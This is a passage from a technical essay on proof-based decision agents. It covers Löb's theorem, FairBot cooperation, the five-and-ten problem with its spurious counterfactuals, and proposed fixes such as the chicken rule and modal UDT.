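Line 4 is the condition that Löb's theorem requires, so the theorem could finish the proof from there, but the stronger assumption makes that unnecessary. The proof needs neither D3 nor a specially constructed self-referential sentence. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for a route that first proves Löb's theorem. But the lemma is just as neutral, since x can be any sentence. If x is "everyone in the group defects", the same proof shows that everyone defects.

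In the discussion under Critch's post, Payor also objected that Löb's theorem is a poor model of why agents should cooperate. He wanted each agent to see that mutual cooperation is possible and then choose it. In his two-agent version, Alice cooperates if she can prove "if it is provable that I cooperate, then Bob cooperates". This treats what Bob can prove about Alice as something she controls, which is meant to stop her from reasoning about Bob reasoning about her, and so on.

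One reader worried that this conditional is also true if there is no proof that Alice cooperates, so Alice might cooperate for no good reason. Payor answered that PA can never prove that no such proof exists, so Alice cannot prove the conditional this way. The discussion also contains a proof that Alice cooperates if and only if it is provable that Bob does. This is FairBot's rule, so Alice makes the same choices as FairBot through different reasoning.

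Payor came to doubt how different the reasoning was. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), he described five related designs, then noticed that their core mechanism resembles Löb's theorem, which he proved by the same method. He later added that the new constructions still seemed better founded to him, though he could not yet explain why.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile because it can depend on the strength of the theories in which the agents search for proofs. This argument fits PrudentBot, which cannot cooperate with its copy if it makes both checks in PA. It fits FairBot less well, since two FairBots can cooperate even when their theories contradict each other.

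## Keeping the agent's own output out of its reasoning

Two FairBots cooperate because PA can prove that they will, but in the five-and-ten problem a proof of the same kind costs the agent 5 dollars. Several repairs are therefore meant to stop an agent from using facts about its own output when it works out what each action would lead to.

### Three quick fixes

*Decision Theories* considers three small changes to naive decision theory. The most direct one forbids the program X from using the line "the output of X is a" in a proof. The bad chain of reasoning in the game with 1 and 10 dollars starts with that line, so the ban seems to block it.

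But X can bypass the ban indirectly. Arithmetic refers to programs by number, and many numbers stand for programs that do exactly what X does. Suppose X proves that some program agent2() outputs a, and also that agent2() and X have the same output. X can then derive "If X outputs b, the payoff is 0" without ever writing the forbidden line. A stricter ban would cover statements about every program equivalent to X, but LaVictoire points out that X provably cannot recognise them all.

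Forbidding proofs from containing a line that states the agent's own output wouldn't block Demski and Garrabrant's proof about the five-and-ten agent, which never has to state outright which bill the agent takes. A ban that did work would also rule out the proof that two FairBots cooperate, because that proof is about both of their outputs.

Adding no safeguard is risky because X may not find the genuine proofs first, even if they look simpler. Slepnev's example with a long computation in the better branch shows that the genuine proof can be the longer one. Also, not every prover starts with short proofs. LaVictoire imagined one that follows the most promising lines first, like a chess program. An opponent who knew how it searches might be able to put an easy spurious proof where it would look first. LaVictoire called this speculative and had no strong intuition about how to fool a prover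 that checks every proof up to some length.

In the last and most interesting of the three fixes, X proves only statements of the form "if my output is x, my opponent's output is y", and then looks up the payoff in a table. When there is no opponent, X has nothing to prove. The table lists 5 for one bill and 10 for the other, so X takes the 10. LaVictoire could not see how an opponent would exploit this version of X in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

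However, X now has to get the table from a source it trusts. It cannot safely deduce the payoffs from the game's code, because naive decision theory failed to do so in the game with 1 and 10 dollars.

The statements about the opponent can also be spurious. Suppose X plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself and proves that it will defect. It can then prove "if I cooperate, my copy defects", because the "if" part is false. It can also prove "if I defect, my copy defects", because the two programs are identical. The table gives 0 for cooperating alone and 1 for mutual defection, so X defects, as it had proved it would. In Newcomb's problem, X would take both boxes if it found a spurious proof that the large box is empty even if X takes only that box.

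### Replacing the agent with a constant

X can calculate the payoff table safely by using the shortcut that one of Slepnev's readers proposed, which replaces each call to the agent with a possible answer. In the five-and-ten problem, this turns the universe U() into two programs:

```
U_5():
    if 5 = 10: return 10
    if 5 = 5: return 5

U_10():
    if 10 = 10: return 10
    if 10 = 5: return 5
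```

U_5() returns 5 and U_10() returns 10, so the agent takes the 10.

Substitution cannot go wrong here because "U_10() returns 10" is a plain statement about a program, with no "if" part that could be false. Neither program refers to the agent, so even a proof that the agent takes the 5 would imply nothing about U_10(). PA could prove that U_10() returns 0 only if PA were inconsistent, since tracing the program's two lines gives a proof in PA that it returns 10. The agent doesn't need proofs, because it can run both programs and compare the results.

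In a reply to a reader, LaVictoire said that making the agent read the table correctly amounts to implementing causal decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein describe the equivalent operation on a diagram of causes and effects. They cut the links between the agent's action and its causes, set the action to the one under consideration, and work out the effects. Everything that does not depend causally on the action stays the same.

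Substitution therefore fails in Nesov's variant of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs agent2(), a differently written copy of the agent. The substitution leaves the call to agent2() in place, so the agent takes both boxes and misses the million.

An obvious remedy is to replace agent2() as well. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a diagram that gives each algorithm a single point, linked to every place where the algorithm runs, so that changing the point changes the agent and all its copies together. The first of two obstacles they found is that someone has to draw the diagram, which means recognising the agent's algorithm in each copy, however that copy is written.

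Second, finding every perfect copy may not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Other programs may be correlated with the agent without containing any reference to it. The diagram needs a rule for how a change to one algorithm affects the others, and they knew of no satisfactory one.

Using proofs to find the copies would bring back the original problem. Suppose the agent replaces every part of the world that it can prove has the same output as itself. If it proves that it returns 5, then any unrelated subroutine that returns 5 also counts as a copy.

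Benson-Tilsen's idea of searching for proofs about policies has the same weakness as substitution, which is that it correctly evaluates programs other than the agent. Suppose the agent in the agent2() problem takes one box, so that agent2() returns 1 and the large box is full. A separate program whose policy is to take both boxes would then get 1,001,000 dollars. The agent could never get this amount, because if it took both boxes, agent2() would change its answer too. An agent that reasons this way is safe from spurious proofs about itself, but it cannot recognise its copies by deduction.

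### A proof about one action only

Another design lets the agent reason about its own output but limits how it may use the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed it in their 2013 work on tiling agents, which are agents whose properties persist over time, for example when they build successors. The agent has a goal G and may take an action only if it has proved "if I take this action, then G". It refers to itself in this statement by quining, as Slepnev's agents do.

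This criterion looks very similar to Slepnev's rule, but Fallenstein (2013) explains in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* why it avoids the five-and-ten problem. An agent that compares actions needs a conditional for each one, and the conditionals about actions it will not take can be spurious. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent needs only the conditional about the action it takes. The "if" part of that conditional is true, so if the proof system is sound, G is true as well.

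Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes a bill only if it has a proof that doing so gives a payoff of at least 7. To take the 5, it would need a proof of "if I take the 5, the payoff is at least 7". If the agent takes the 5, the payoff is 5, so a sound system cannot prove that statement. The agent can therefore take only the 10. A proof that the agent does not take the 5 would make the statement provable, but if the agent then took the 5, the proof's conclusion would be false.

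With this design, the agent no longer compares actions. Fallenstein calls such an agent a satisficer, because it looks for an action that is good enough. If the goal is a payoff of at least 5, both bills qualify and the agent may take either. If the goal is at least 11, neither bill qualifies. The designer has to choose the threshold, and choosing it well requires some knowledge of the payoffs of the available actions.

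This loss can matter even though, as Fallenstein notes, a realistic agent usually cannot find the best possible action, let alone prove that it is the best. A more modest aim than maximising can bring the problem back. Fallenstein defines a "meliorizer" as an agent with a fallback action, which it takes unless it finds a proof, within a time limit, that some other action brings more. Such a proof has to include a conditional about the fallback. If the fallback is the 10, the agent may prove that if it takes the 10, it gets 1. It then takes the 5, which makes the conditional true.

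Demski and Garrabrant's agent fits this definition, with the 10 as its fallback. The fault therefore comes from comparing an action with one the agent does not take, even if the agent compares only two actions and never looks for the best one.

Löb's theorem also created a problem for the tiling project. Before approving a successor that uses the same proof system, an agent would ideally prove that whatever the successor proves is true, but by Löb's theorem it cannot prove this in general. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility and therefore do compare actions.

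### Gaifman's ban on circular reasons

Philosophers had proposed keeping an agent's choice out of its own reasoning well before anyone wrote about proof-based agents. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, argues for this because he considers circular reasons incoherent, whether or not they lead to bad results. He models his argument on the liar paradox, which arises from the sentence "This sentence is false." Finding out whether that sentence is true requires first finding out whether it is true, so the search never ends. The truth-teller, "This sentence is true," does not lead to a contradiction, but Gaifman considers it just as defective because it has the same loop.

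In one of his examples, Eve is deciding whether to lend 1,000 dollars to Clive, who promises to repay it with 500 dollars of interest. She combines her own estimates with those of Cassandra, an expert, weighting Cassandra's by her track record. Cassandra warns Eve that Clive will probably break his promise, but also predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway.

In Gaifman's figures, not lending is worth 0 to Eve. If Cassandra's weight is 0.8, lending has an expected value of −0.86, so Eve should refuse. But refusing would make Cassandra's second prediction false. Her record would get worse, her weight would fall to 0.7, and the expected value of lending would rise to 0.36, so Eve should lend. Lending would make the prediction true and raise Cassandra's weight above 0.8, which would make refusing the better choice again.

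Gaifman calls the opposite case Jonah's puzzle. Jonah gives the same kind of advice but adds, "And I know you'll take my advice." Taking the advice improves his record, which gives Eve another reason to take it. Suppose his weight starts at 0.7, with the other figures unchanged. If Eve lends, Jonah's prediction was wrong, so his weight falls and lending looks even better. If she refuses, his prediction was right, so his weight rises to perhaps 0.8 and refusing looks right. Either choice confirms itself, much as both of LaVictoire's chains do.

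Gaifman's solution is the same in both cases. Eve may not use an expert's advice to make a choice while also using that choice as evidence of the expert's reliability. She may count the second prediction in the expert's record later, but not in this decision. Eve therefore refuses to lend when advised by Cassandra, whose weight stays at 0.8, and lends when advised by Jonah, whose weight stays at 0.7.

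He generalises this into the acyclicity principle. An agent's reasons for choosing an option can refer to the available options, but they must not refer in any essential way to the act of choosing. The exception is signalling, when the agent wants someone else to know about the choice. For example, a person may meet a friend at the airport so that the friend knows they chose to come.

The principle would bar X from using "the output is a" as a reason for outputting a. But it is hard to turn into a program. Gaifman bans indirect references as well as direct ones, and X cannot always recognise an indirect reference to itself. He also says he has no formal language for stating reasons. His principle relies on a distinction between making something true and choosing to make it true, which is hard to draw for a program that simply returns 5.

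The principle also makes it harder to justify cooperation between copies. Gaifman rejects the argument that twins should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they reason alike. He considers it circular and self-defeating, since a player who concludes that the twin will cooperate does better by defecting. He adds that being similar does not make the twins' choices depend on each other, just as two identical coins tossed in separate rooms are not expected to land the same way each time.

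Unlike coins, identical deterministic programs cannot produce different outputs. Gaifman allows a player to cooperate if facts that aren't about anyone's reasons make it likely that both players will act alike, and the shared source code seems to be such a fact. He also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. He argues that after enough trials in which people who take one box get rich, an agent should stop treating the contents of the box as independent of the choice, even though the box was filled earlier.

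Under this principle, the agent treats its choice as independent of every event the choice has no bearing on. The agent must first decide which events those are, which Gaifman admits can be "quite tricky". A program facing agent2() has to work out that agent2() is a copy, and substitution failed at that same step.

### Being certain and still having to decide

Gaifman's principle implies two older claims. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that an agent that is still deliberating cannot know what it will choose, because knowing the choice ends the deliberation. For the same reason, the agent cannot rule out an option and still treat it as available. Wolfgang Spohn went further and claimed that a deliberating agent should not assign any probabilities to its own options.

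An expected-utility maximiser loses very little by following Spohn's ban. To evaluate an action, the agent needs the probability of each outcome *given* that action. Gaifman repeats Spohn's observation that the probabilities of the actions make no difference to the result, as long as none is zero. The exception matters here because an agent that has proved it will not take the 10 is certain of it, and would give that action a probability of zero.

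Learning one's own choice early can be harmless. Gaifman imagines someone who has settled on a method of choosing but is slow at arithmetic. A friend who knows the method does the calculation faster and announces the answer, and the person acts on it. Gaifman sees nothing incoherent in this, since the person has already chosen the method and uses the friend only as a calculator. Although X also follows a fixed method, the proof in the bad chain does more than give X's output early. X outputs a only because it finds the proof, whereas the friend's answer would have been the same if she had kept it to herself.

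In *Decision and Prediction*, Hieronymi challenges an idea close to Levi's claim, that certainty about a decision makes it unreasonable or impossible to decide. She starts with what she calls happy cases, in which people are certain they will do what they have good reason to do, such as take a job or marry their partner. They still have to decide, and it would be unreasonable for them not to.

Levi could reply that such people are certain only because they have, in effect, already decided. Hieronymi therefore gives a case in which the certainty comes from someone else. A close friend predicts how a person will make a complicated and important decision, and the person fully believes the friend but does not yet see the reasons. The prediction does not interfere as the person works through the decision. If anything, the person becomes more confident that the friend was right.

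Hieronymi argues that "Will I do it?" and "Should I do it?" are different questions, since evidence about what a person is like bears on the first and the merits of the action bear on the second. The future has to be open only in the sense that it depends on the decision, and a person who is certain of their decision can also be certain of what depends on it. She thinks trouble starts when people predict that they will do something other than what they would want themselves to do.

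Spohn's later work also gives a larger role to the agent's view of its own decision. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), he tries to show that cooperating in a single Prisoner's Dilemma can be rational. He allows the players' actions to be correlated and considers the decision from what he calls a "reflexive point of view".

Hieronymi's reply seems right for people, which suggests that a complete ban on self-prediction is stronger than necessary. Someone who is certain of taking a job does not conclude that turning it down would bring a million dollars, or nothing. Once X has proved what it will do, it can prove either one, because a material conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false. An agent could perhaps know its choice in advance without harm if it used a better conditional. As long as it uses the material conditional,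 it has to make sure that PA cannot prove which actions it will not take, which is the purpose of the chicken rule.

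## Making the agent's own action unprovable: the chicken rule

Under the chicken rule, an agent immediately takes any action that it can prove it will not take. If the agent's theory is sound, the rule is never triggered, because taking the action would make one of the theory's theorems false. The theory therefore cannot prove that the agent will avoid any particular action, so no such proof can produce a spurious counterfactual.

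Vladimir Nesov wrote in a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that he had worked out the rule in April 2011 as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev published it that December and called it playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

One of Slepnev's readers proposed the opposite rule, under which the agent ignores any action it has proved it will not take. The reply was that the agent would then choose based on a proof, regardless of what the actions bring. If the theory proved that the agent takes the 5, the agent would drop the 10 from its list and take the 5. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) similarly argues that, by Löb's theorem, an agent that obeys any proof about its own action can end up taking any action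 at all, so a safe agent must be willing to defy such a proof.

### The agent with an oracle

Slepnev's agent uses a provability oracle for a theory S, such as PA. It has three steps:

1. For each action a, ask whether S proves "the agent does not take a". If it does, take a immediately.
2. For each action a, find a number u for which S proves "if the agent takes a, the utility is u". If some action has no such number, give up.
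3. Take the action with the largest u.

Slepnev tested this agent on the same version of Newcomb's problem as before, in which action 1 takes the single box and action 2 takes both. He used two lemmas to prove that the agent takes the single box.

**Lemma 1.** S proves from the code of the universe alone that action 1 brings 1,000,000 and action 2 brings 1,000.

**Lemma 2.** S does not prove any other payoff for either action. Suppose it also proved that action 1 brings 42. The universe returns only one number, so the two conditionals about action 1 can both hold only if the agent does not take it. S would therefore prove that the agent does not take action 1. In step 1, the agent would then take an action that S proved it does not take, which is impossible if S is sound. The same argument works for any other wrong number, and for action 2.

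If S is sound, step 1 finds nothing, step 2 finds payoffs of 1,000,000 and 1,000, and the agent takes the single box. The order in which the agent looks at possible payoffs no longer matters, because S can prove only one payoff for each action.

Slepnev valued the result mainly because it gives a clear sense in which the agent's choice is optimal. If S proves that one action is best, the agent takes that action. The universe is still deterministic, but S cannot prove which action the agent will take.

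The guarantee covers only worlds in which S can prove a payoff for every action. A reader suggested that the agent, instead of giving up, assign a payoff of 0 to any action whose payoff S can't prove. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but he was reluctant to call the resulting agent optimal. Worlds with unprovable payoffs often come from games between players with different interests, for which he had no good solution.

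### Why consistency is not enough

Slepnev first wrote that an agent that played chicken would make S inconsistent, but changed the word to "unsound" after a reader objected. S is inconsistent only if it proves both that the agent does not take an action and that it does. When an ordinary program halts, PA can prove what it returned by tracing the run, but this agent consults an oracle. PA can confirm the oracle's answer "yes, this is provable" by checking the proof, but it cannot confirm a "no", because proving any statement unprovable would amount to proving PA's own consistency.

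If S is consistent, it cannot prove that the agent does not take the first action the agent checks, but consistency does not rule out such a proof for the second action. Suppose the agent checks action 1 first, and S proves that the agent does not take it. S can then also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that the agent takes action 1, so S is inconsistent. If S instead proves that the agent does not take action 2, it could prove that the agent takes action 2 only by first proving that the check on action 1 found nothing, which a consistent S cannot do.

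An example is the consistent but unsound theory mentioned earlier, PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent". It proves that it is inconsistent, and therefore that it can prove everything, including that the agent does not take the first action on its list. From this and the agent's code, the theory proves that the agent does take the first action, and so does not take the second. The oracle reports what the theory really proves. It answers no for the first action, because the theory is consistent, and yes for the second, so the agent takes the second action.

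| Theory | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Sound | Takes the action with the best provable payoff, if every action has one |
| Consistent, but proves its own inconsistency | Takes the second action it checks |
| Inconsistent | Takes the first action it checks |

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that uses the theory in the middle row and checks action 1 first takes both boxes and gets 1,000. In these two cases the action depends on the order of the checks and not on the payoffs. It isn't random, as someone objecting to the rule might expect from an unsound theory, but this is hardly better. The designer therefore has to choose a theory they can trust. Trusting PA is a modest requirement, and one of Slepnev's readers remarked that it adds little to a design that already needs an impossible oracle.

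The proof doesn't require full soundness. Nisan (2012) wrote a similar agent with two actions as a formula of PA in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*. That agent never plays chicken as long as PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" is consistent. The theory in the middle row fails the analogous condition because it proves its own inconsistency.

Another reader thought that the proof undermined itself, because any theory that proves the agent takes action 1 also proves that it does not take action 2, which should trigger the rule. But the oracle does not have to consult the theory in which people analyse the agent. It can answer questions about PA while people reason in set theory, which proves that PA is sound. PA itself cannot prove Lemma 2. The agent could use set theory instead, but the analysis would then have to assume that set theory is sound.

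### The five-and-ten problem with the rule

Line 8 of Benson-Tilsen's nine-line derivation is "if it is provable that the agent takes 5, then the agent takes 5". The derivation applies Löb's theorem to this line to prove that the agent takes the 5. The chicken rule removes line 8, so the theorem can't be applied.

Suppose it is provable that the agent takes the 5. Then it is also provable that the agent does not take the 10, as in line 5. Without the rule, the agent goes on to the spurious theorem in line 7. With the rule, it takes the 10 in step 1 and never reaches the payoffs. If the agent checks the 10 first, PA can prove all this, so PA proves that if it is provable that the agent takes the 5, then the agent takes the 10, which is the reverse of line 8. If the agent checks the 5 first, it could still take the 5, but only if PA also proved that it does not, which would make PA inconsistent.

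The genuine theorems depend only on the universe's code, so the rule does not affect them. The agent finds both and takes the 10.

Unlike substitution, the rule also lets the agent recognise its copies. The agent still takes only one box when the predictor runs agent2(), and it can cooperate with an identical program in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Unlike cooperation between FairBots, this cooperation depends on the payoffs. Nisan's agent treats the two actions differently, because it defects whenever it has no proof that cooperating is better. Nisan checked what happens when the payoffs for cooperating and defecting are swapped, and found that two copies of the agent reach the better joint outcome in both versions of the game. His first proof for the ordinary version used Löb's theorem, but Slepnev doubted that the theorem was necessary, and Nisan later proved both cases without it.

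### A version without an oracle

In March 2012, Nesov described how an ordinary program could follow the rule. The program cannot prevent PA from proving what it does, but it only needs to avoid finding such a proof before it decides.

Suppose the honest theorem about each action has a proof of at most L characters, and the agent searches proofs in order of length. It will have found all the honest theorems by the time it has tried every proof of up to L characters. Nesov's first idea was to apply the chicken rule to this part of the search, so that if the agent finds a proof that it does not take some action, it takes that action.

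But this protects the agent only from proofs about its own action, and the agent could still find a spurious payoff. Suppose the search finds a genuine proof that taking the 10 yields 10 and a spurious proof that it yields 0, each within L characters. Together they imply that the agent does not take the 10, but the combined proof may be a few lines longer than 2L characters. A guard that checked only proofs of up to L characters would miss it, and the agent might act on the spurious payoff.

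Nesov therefore extended the guard to cover the joined proof. If the search could find a spurious payoff within L characters, the guarded search would also find the proof that the agent does not take the action. The agent would then take it, so PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, the search cannot find a spurious payoff for any action whose true payoff has a proof of at most L characters.

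The consistency of PA is enough for this version. If the rule ever made the agent take an action, the steps of the run would give a proof in PA that the agent took it, contradicting the proof that triggered the rule.

The designer has to know L, or at least an upper bound on it. This means knowing beforehand that the world allows an honest proof about every action, and roughly how long those proofs are. This requirement brings back the "magic constant" that Slepnev used the oracle to remove. Guessing too high is safe but slows the agent down, since doubling the length of the proofs roughly squares the number of strings it has to test. If the guess is too low, the agent may miss an honest theorem, and the guarantee no longer holds.

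### The only safe search order in Benson-Tilsen's model

The agents in Benson-Tilsen's model go through a fixed list of payoffs and store the first one that PA can prove. They have no separate chicken rule, but he shows that they can get its effect by starting each list with a payoff at least as high as any the universe could give. The list can also start with infinity, treated as a symbol greater than every number.

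Suppose the agent tests infinity first for every action. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, it would also prove that this action brings infinity, so the agent would store infinity for it and then take an action with infinity stored. But no action brings infinity, so PA can prove that an action does only if it also proves that the agent does not take it. The agent would therefore take an action that PA had proved it does not take, as the chicken rule requires. Since PA is sound, this never happens, and the agent stores the true payoff of every action.

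Starting from a lower value can make the agent choose the worse action. Suppose payoffs can range from 0 to 10, action 1 brings 10, action 2 brings 8, and the agent tests 7 first for both. Since ties go to the higher-numbered action, action 2 dominates action 1, and the agent gets 8 instead of 10.

Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that this is the only search order that guarantees the best action for a designer who knows only the actions and the possible payoffs. The proof concerns the action with the lowest first-tested payoff. If some possible payoff is higher than that, then in some universe another action brings the higher payoff and therefore dominates this action. The agent then never takes this action, even if it would bring far more.

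The last step requires that the neglected action could bring a higher payoff, so there is a small exception when payoffs have a maximum. Suppose there are two actions and the payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 10. An agent that tests 10 first for action 1 and 9 first for action 2 also always gets the best payoff, because action 1 can dominate action 2 only when action 1 brings the maximum of 10.

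Benson-Tilsen's corollary applies only to agents with an oracle and fixed lists of payoffs, in universes where each action has a fixed, provable payoff. So it does not show that every proof-based agent needs the chicken rule, despite his heading "Playing chicken is the only way to win". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's satisficer avoids the five-and-ten problem without the rule, but it no longer compares actions. Benson-Tilsen calls his result "some small evidence" that agents which know all the consequences of their beliefs may have to limit what they know about themselves.

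### What the agent gives up

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. One reply is that the agent loses little. Its action depends on what it finds out about the payoffs, so it has no use for a prediction of that action while it is still finding out. After acting, it can observe what it did and add this to its axioms before the next decision. A theory stronger than the agent's own can also predict the action beforehand.

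The loss is more serious when another program needs to predict the agent's action. If FairBot and an agent with the chicken rule both use PA, FairBot defects because it never finds a proof that the agent cooperates. Such a proof would also show that the agent does not defect, so the rule would make the agent defect, and PA would have proved something false. Nesov noted that the rule only has to keep statements like "I cooperate" from being provable. The agent can still prove "If I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", which is the statement it uses in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This does not help FairBot, which needs an unconditional proof that the agent cooperates.

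Benson-Tilsen also asks, but does not answer, whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would delete the rule. The rule protects the agent by being in the code, since the proofs it prevents are proofs about that code. It is not clear that the agent could see this, and deleting the rule might look harmless because a sound theory never triggers it. PA cannot prove that the agent with the rule takes the 10, because that would show that it does not take the 5. The agent therefore cannot prove in PA that keeping the rule would earn it 10.

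He also doubted that the rule would carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to immediately take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework this may give such actions only an infinitely small probability.

### Facts that go with the action

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that a spurious counterfactual can get past the rule through something linked to the action. In its first example, an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose, and no other. Brain scans show that it will picture a 5, and the agent can also prove that if it takes the 10, it will picture a 10. Taking the 10 would then mean picturing both numbers, which is a contradiction, so the agent can prove any claim about the payoff from taking the 10. A second example replaces the mental picture with a perfect predictor. The post claims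 that the rule does not help in either case, because the agent never proves anything about which bill it will take.

This objection does not work against the version with an oracle. The two facts about the picture together imply that the agent does not take the 10, so that is also provable, even if the agent never wrote out the proof. The oracle would report it in step 1, and the agent would take the 10. A sound theory therefore cannot contain both facts. The objection does work against a weaker rule that checks only the statements the agent has already proved. Nesov extended his guard beyond L to deal with this kind of gap.

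The post's more general complaint is that the rule is a "hack", because it avoids one contradiction without explaining how to construct counterfactuals. This seems fair, since Slepnev admitted in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that he could not say exactly what separates a "silly" counterfactual from a "serious" one.

### When the order of the checks matters

The order of the checks in step 1 can matter when two agents play each other, even though none of the checks succeeds if the theory is sound. A LessWrong contributor showed this in March 2013. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, agent X first checks whether PA proves that X does not defect. Agent Y is the same, except that it first checks whether PA proves that Y does not cooperate. Each cooperates with an exact copy of itself, but when X plays Y, X gives up in step 2.

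PA cannot prove that it is consistent, so whatever it proves about X and Y must also hold if it is inconsistent. In that case, the oracle would answer yes to every question, and each agent would take the first action it checks. X would defect and get 3, while Y would cooperate and get 0. So the only payoff PA could prove for X's defecting is 3, and the only one it could prove for Y's cooperating is 0.

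Y always gets at least 1 by defecting, so it will not cooperate. Suppose that X finds a payoff for both of its actions. The payoff for defecting must be 3, the most X can get, so X defects and actually gets 3. But X can get 3 only if Y cooperates, which Y will not do. X therefore cannot find a payoff for both actions, and it gives up.

Slepnev replied that he had claimed success only for identical agents, and that cooperation between different ones probably needed a new idea. Another commenter suggested dropping the chicken rule and using a stronger oracle to look through all theorems of the form "if the agent takes a, it gets at least u". The agent would take the action with the highest u, or return an error if there was no highest. This design fails because of another self-fulfilling proof. If PA proves that the agent returns an error, it also proves that the agent takes none of the actions,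 so it proves every statement of that form, however high u is. There is then no highest u, and the agent returns an error. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent returns an error.

The commenter then suggested that the agent keep the rule but go through the theorems of PA in order and take action a as soon as "the agent does not take a" appears. This helps if the two agents go through the theorems in similar enough orders for PA to prove that they would stop at the same action. Otherwise the problem returns.

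The requirement that the theorems also hold if PA is inconsistent does no harm to a single agent in a fair world, because each action brings the same payoff either way. But an unfair world can exploit the rule. Suppose an agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a box. The box is empty if PA proves that the agent does not take it, and holds 10 dollars otherwise. The chicken rule ensures that PA has no such proof, so the box is full. The agent still takes the 5 dollars, because its theorems must also hold in the case where PA is inconsistent and the box is empty.

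Suppose it is provable that taking the box brings nothing. The agent compares 0 with 5, so it will take the box only if the chicken rule makes it. The rule does this only if PA proves that the agent does not take the box, and then the box is empty. So if it is provable that taking the box brings nothing, then taking the box brings nothing, and by Löb's theorem PA proves that taking the box brings nothing. The payoff of 0 comes from a case that never occurs, in which the agent takes the box only because the chicken rule requires it.

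## Searching from the best outcome downwards: modal UDT

The chicken rule protects an agent by keeping its own action unprovable. An agent can get much the same protection without the rule by asking about the best outcome first and working down. Slepnev proposed such an agent in 2014, when he restated the oracle version of UDT in provability logic. Researchers call it modal UDT because provability logic is a modal logic, which has an operator such as "necessarily" or, here, "provably". The restatement also makes it possible to calculate what the agent does.

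### A logic simple enough to compute with

Provability logic (GL, after Gödel and Löb) contains variables for sentences, the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if", and the box. It has no numbers and no programs. It can express that a sentence is provable, but not how long the proof is or how it goes. GL has all the laws of ordinary propositional logic and two axioms of its own:

- □(P implies Q) implies (□P implies □Q).
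- □(□P implies P) implies □P.

One axiom is the derivability condition D2, and the other is Löb's theorem in the form that PA can prove. There are also two rules: from P and "P implies Q" one may infer Q, and if P is a theorem, so is □P.

This is all PA can prove about provability in such simple terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence that results from putting sentences of arithmetic in place of the variables. Yet a program can always find out whether GL proves a given formula, which no program can do for PA. This can take very long for long formulas, but *A primer on provability logic*, an introduction for people who study these agents, suggests that this may not matter because the formulas of interest are mostly short. Two of the researchers behind the FairBot paper wrote such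 a program, and Barasz and colleagues used it to check their results.

Sentences about these agents refer to themselves, and the fixed-point theorem for GL, which de Jongh and Sambin proved independently in 1975, removes the self-reference. If p occurs in A(p) only inside boxes, the equation "p is equivalent to A(p)" has a solution that does not mention p. A program can compute this solution, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. The condition about boxes is necessary because every sentence solves the truth-teller's equation, "p is equivalent to p", and no sentence solves the liar's, "p is equivalent to not p".

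Proof-based agents meet the condition because they cannot run the world and only check what is provable about it, even though the world may run them. The equation for such an agent's action therefore mentions that action only inside boxes, so the action is always well defined.

For formulas without variables, the calculation is easy enough to do by hand. One works out whether the formula is true at level 0, level 1, level 2 and so on, using two rules:

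- At level 0, □P is true for every P.
- At any higher level, □P is true if P is true at all the levels below.

PA proves the formula if and only if it is true at every level. After finitely many levels the value stops changing, and this final value is the formula's actual truth value. Level 0 represents the possibility, which PA can't rule out, that PA is inconsistent and proves everything. The levels are a simple form of the possible-worlds models that logicians use for GL.

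A Henkin sentence p, which is equivalent to □p, is true at level 0 because every □P is true there. It is true at each higher level because it is true at all the levels below, so PA proves it. Gödel's sentence p, which is equivalent to not □p, is false at level 0 and true at every level above, so it is true but unprovable, and it is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

### The agent

Modal UDT has a finite list of outcomes, ranked from best to worst, and a finite list of actions. It also has a provability oracle:

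```
for each outcome, from best to worst:
    for each action, in a fixed order:
        if PA proves "if I take this action, this outcome happens":
            take the action and stop
take a default action
```

With three outcomes and two actions, the agent asks at most six questions. Modal UDT checks every action for one payoff before moving to the next payoff, whereas Benson-Tilsen's agents check every payoff for one action before moving to the next action. Modal UDT's search order protects it from spurious proofs.

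As with Slepnev's first agent, a spurious proof of a high payoff cannot harm the agent if PA is sound. If PA proved that taking the 5-dollar bill brings 10 dollars, and the agent took it for that reason, the theorem would be false.

Even if there is a spurious proof of a low payoff, it can't keep the agent from acting on a proof of a higher one, because the agent checks higher payoffs first. If PA proves both that taking the 10-dollar bill brings 10 and that taking it brings 0, the agent acts before it checks for 0. So modal UDT always does at least as well as the best outcome PA can prove for any of its actions.

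PA may still be able to prove that the agent does not take some action. If it does, PA also proves that if the agent takes this action, it gets the best outcome on the list. The search therefore ends while the agent is still checking that outcome, and by soundness the agent gets it. So either modal UDT gets the best outcome on its list, or PA cannot exclude any of its actions. The search order thus has the same effect as the chicken rule, except where the agent gets the best outcome anyway. The search needs a best outcome to start from, so it would not work if payoffs could be arbitrarily high.

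### The five-and-ten problem as an equation

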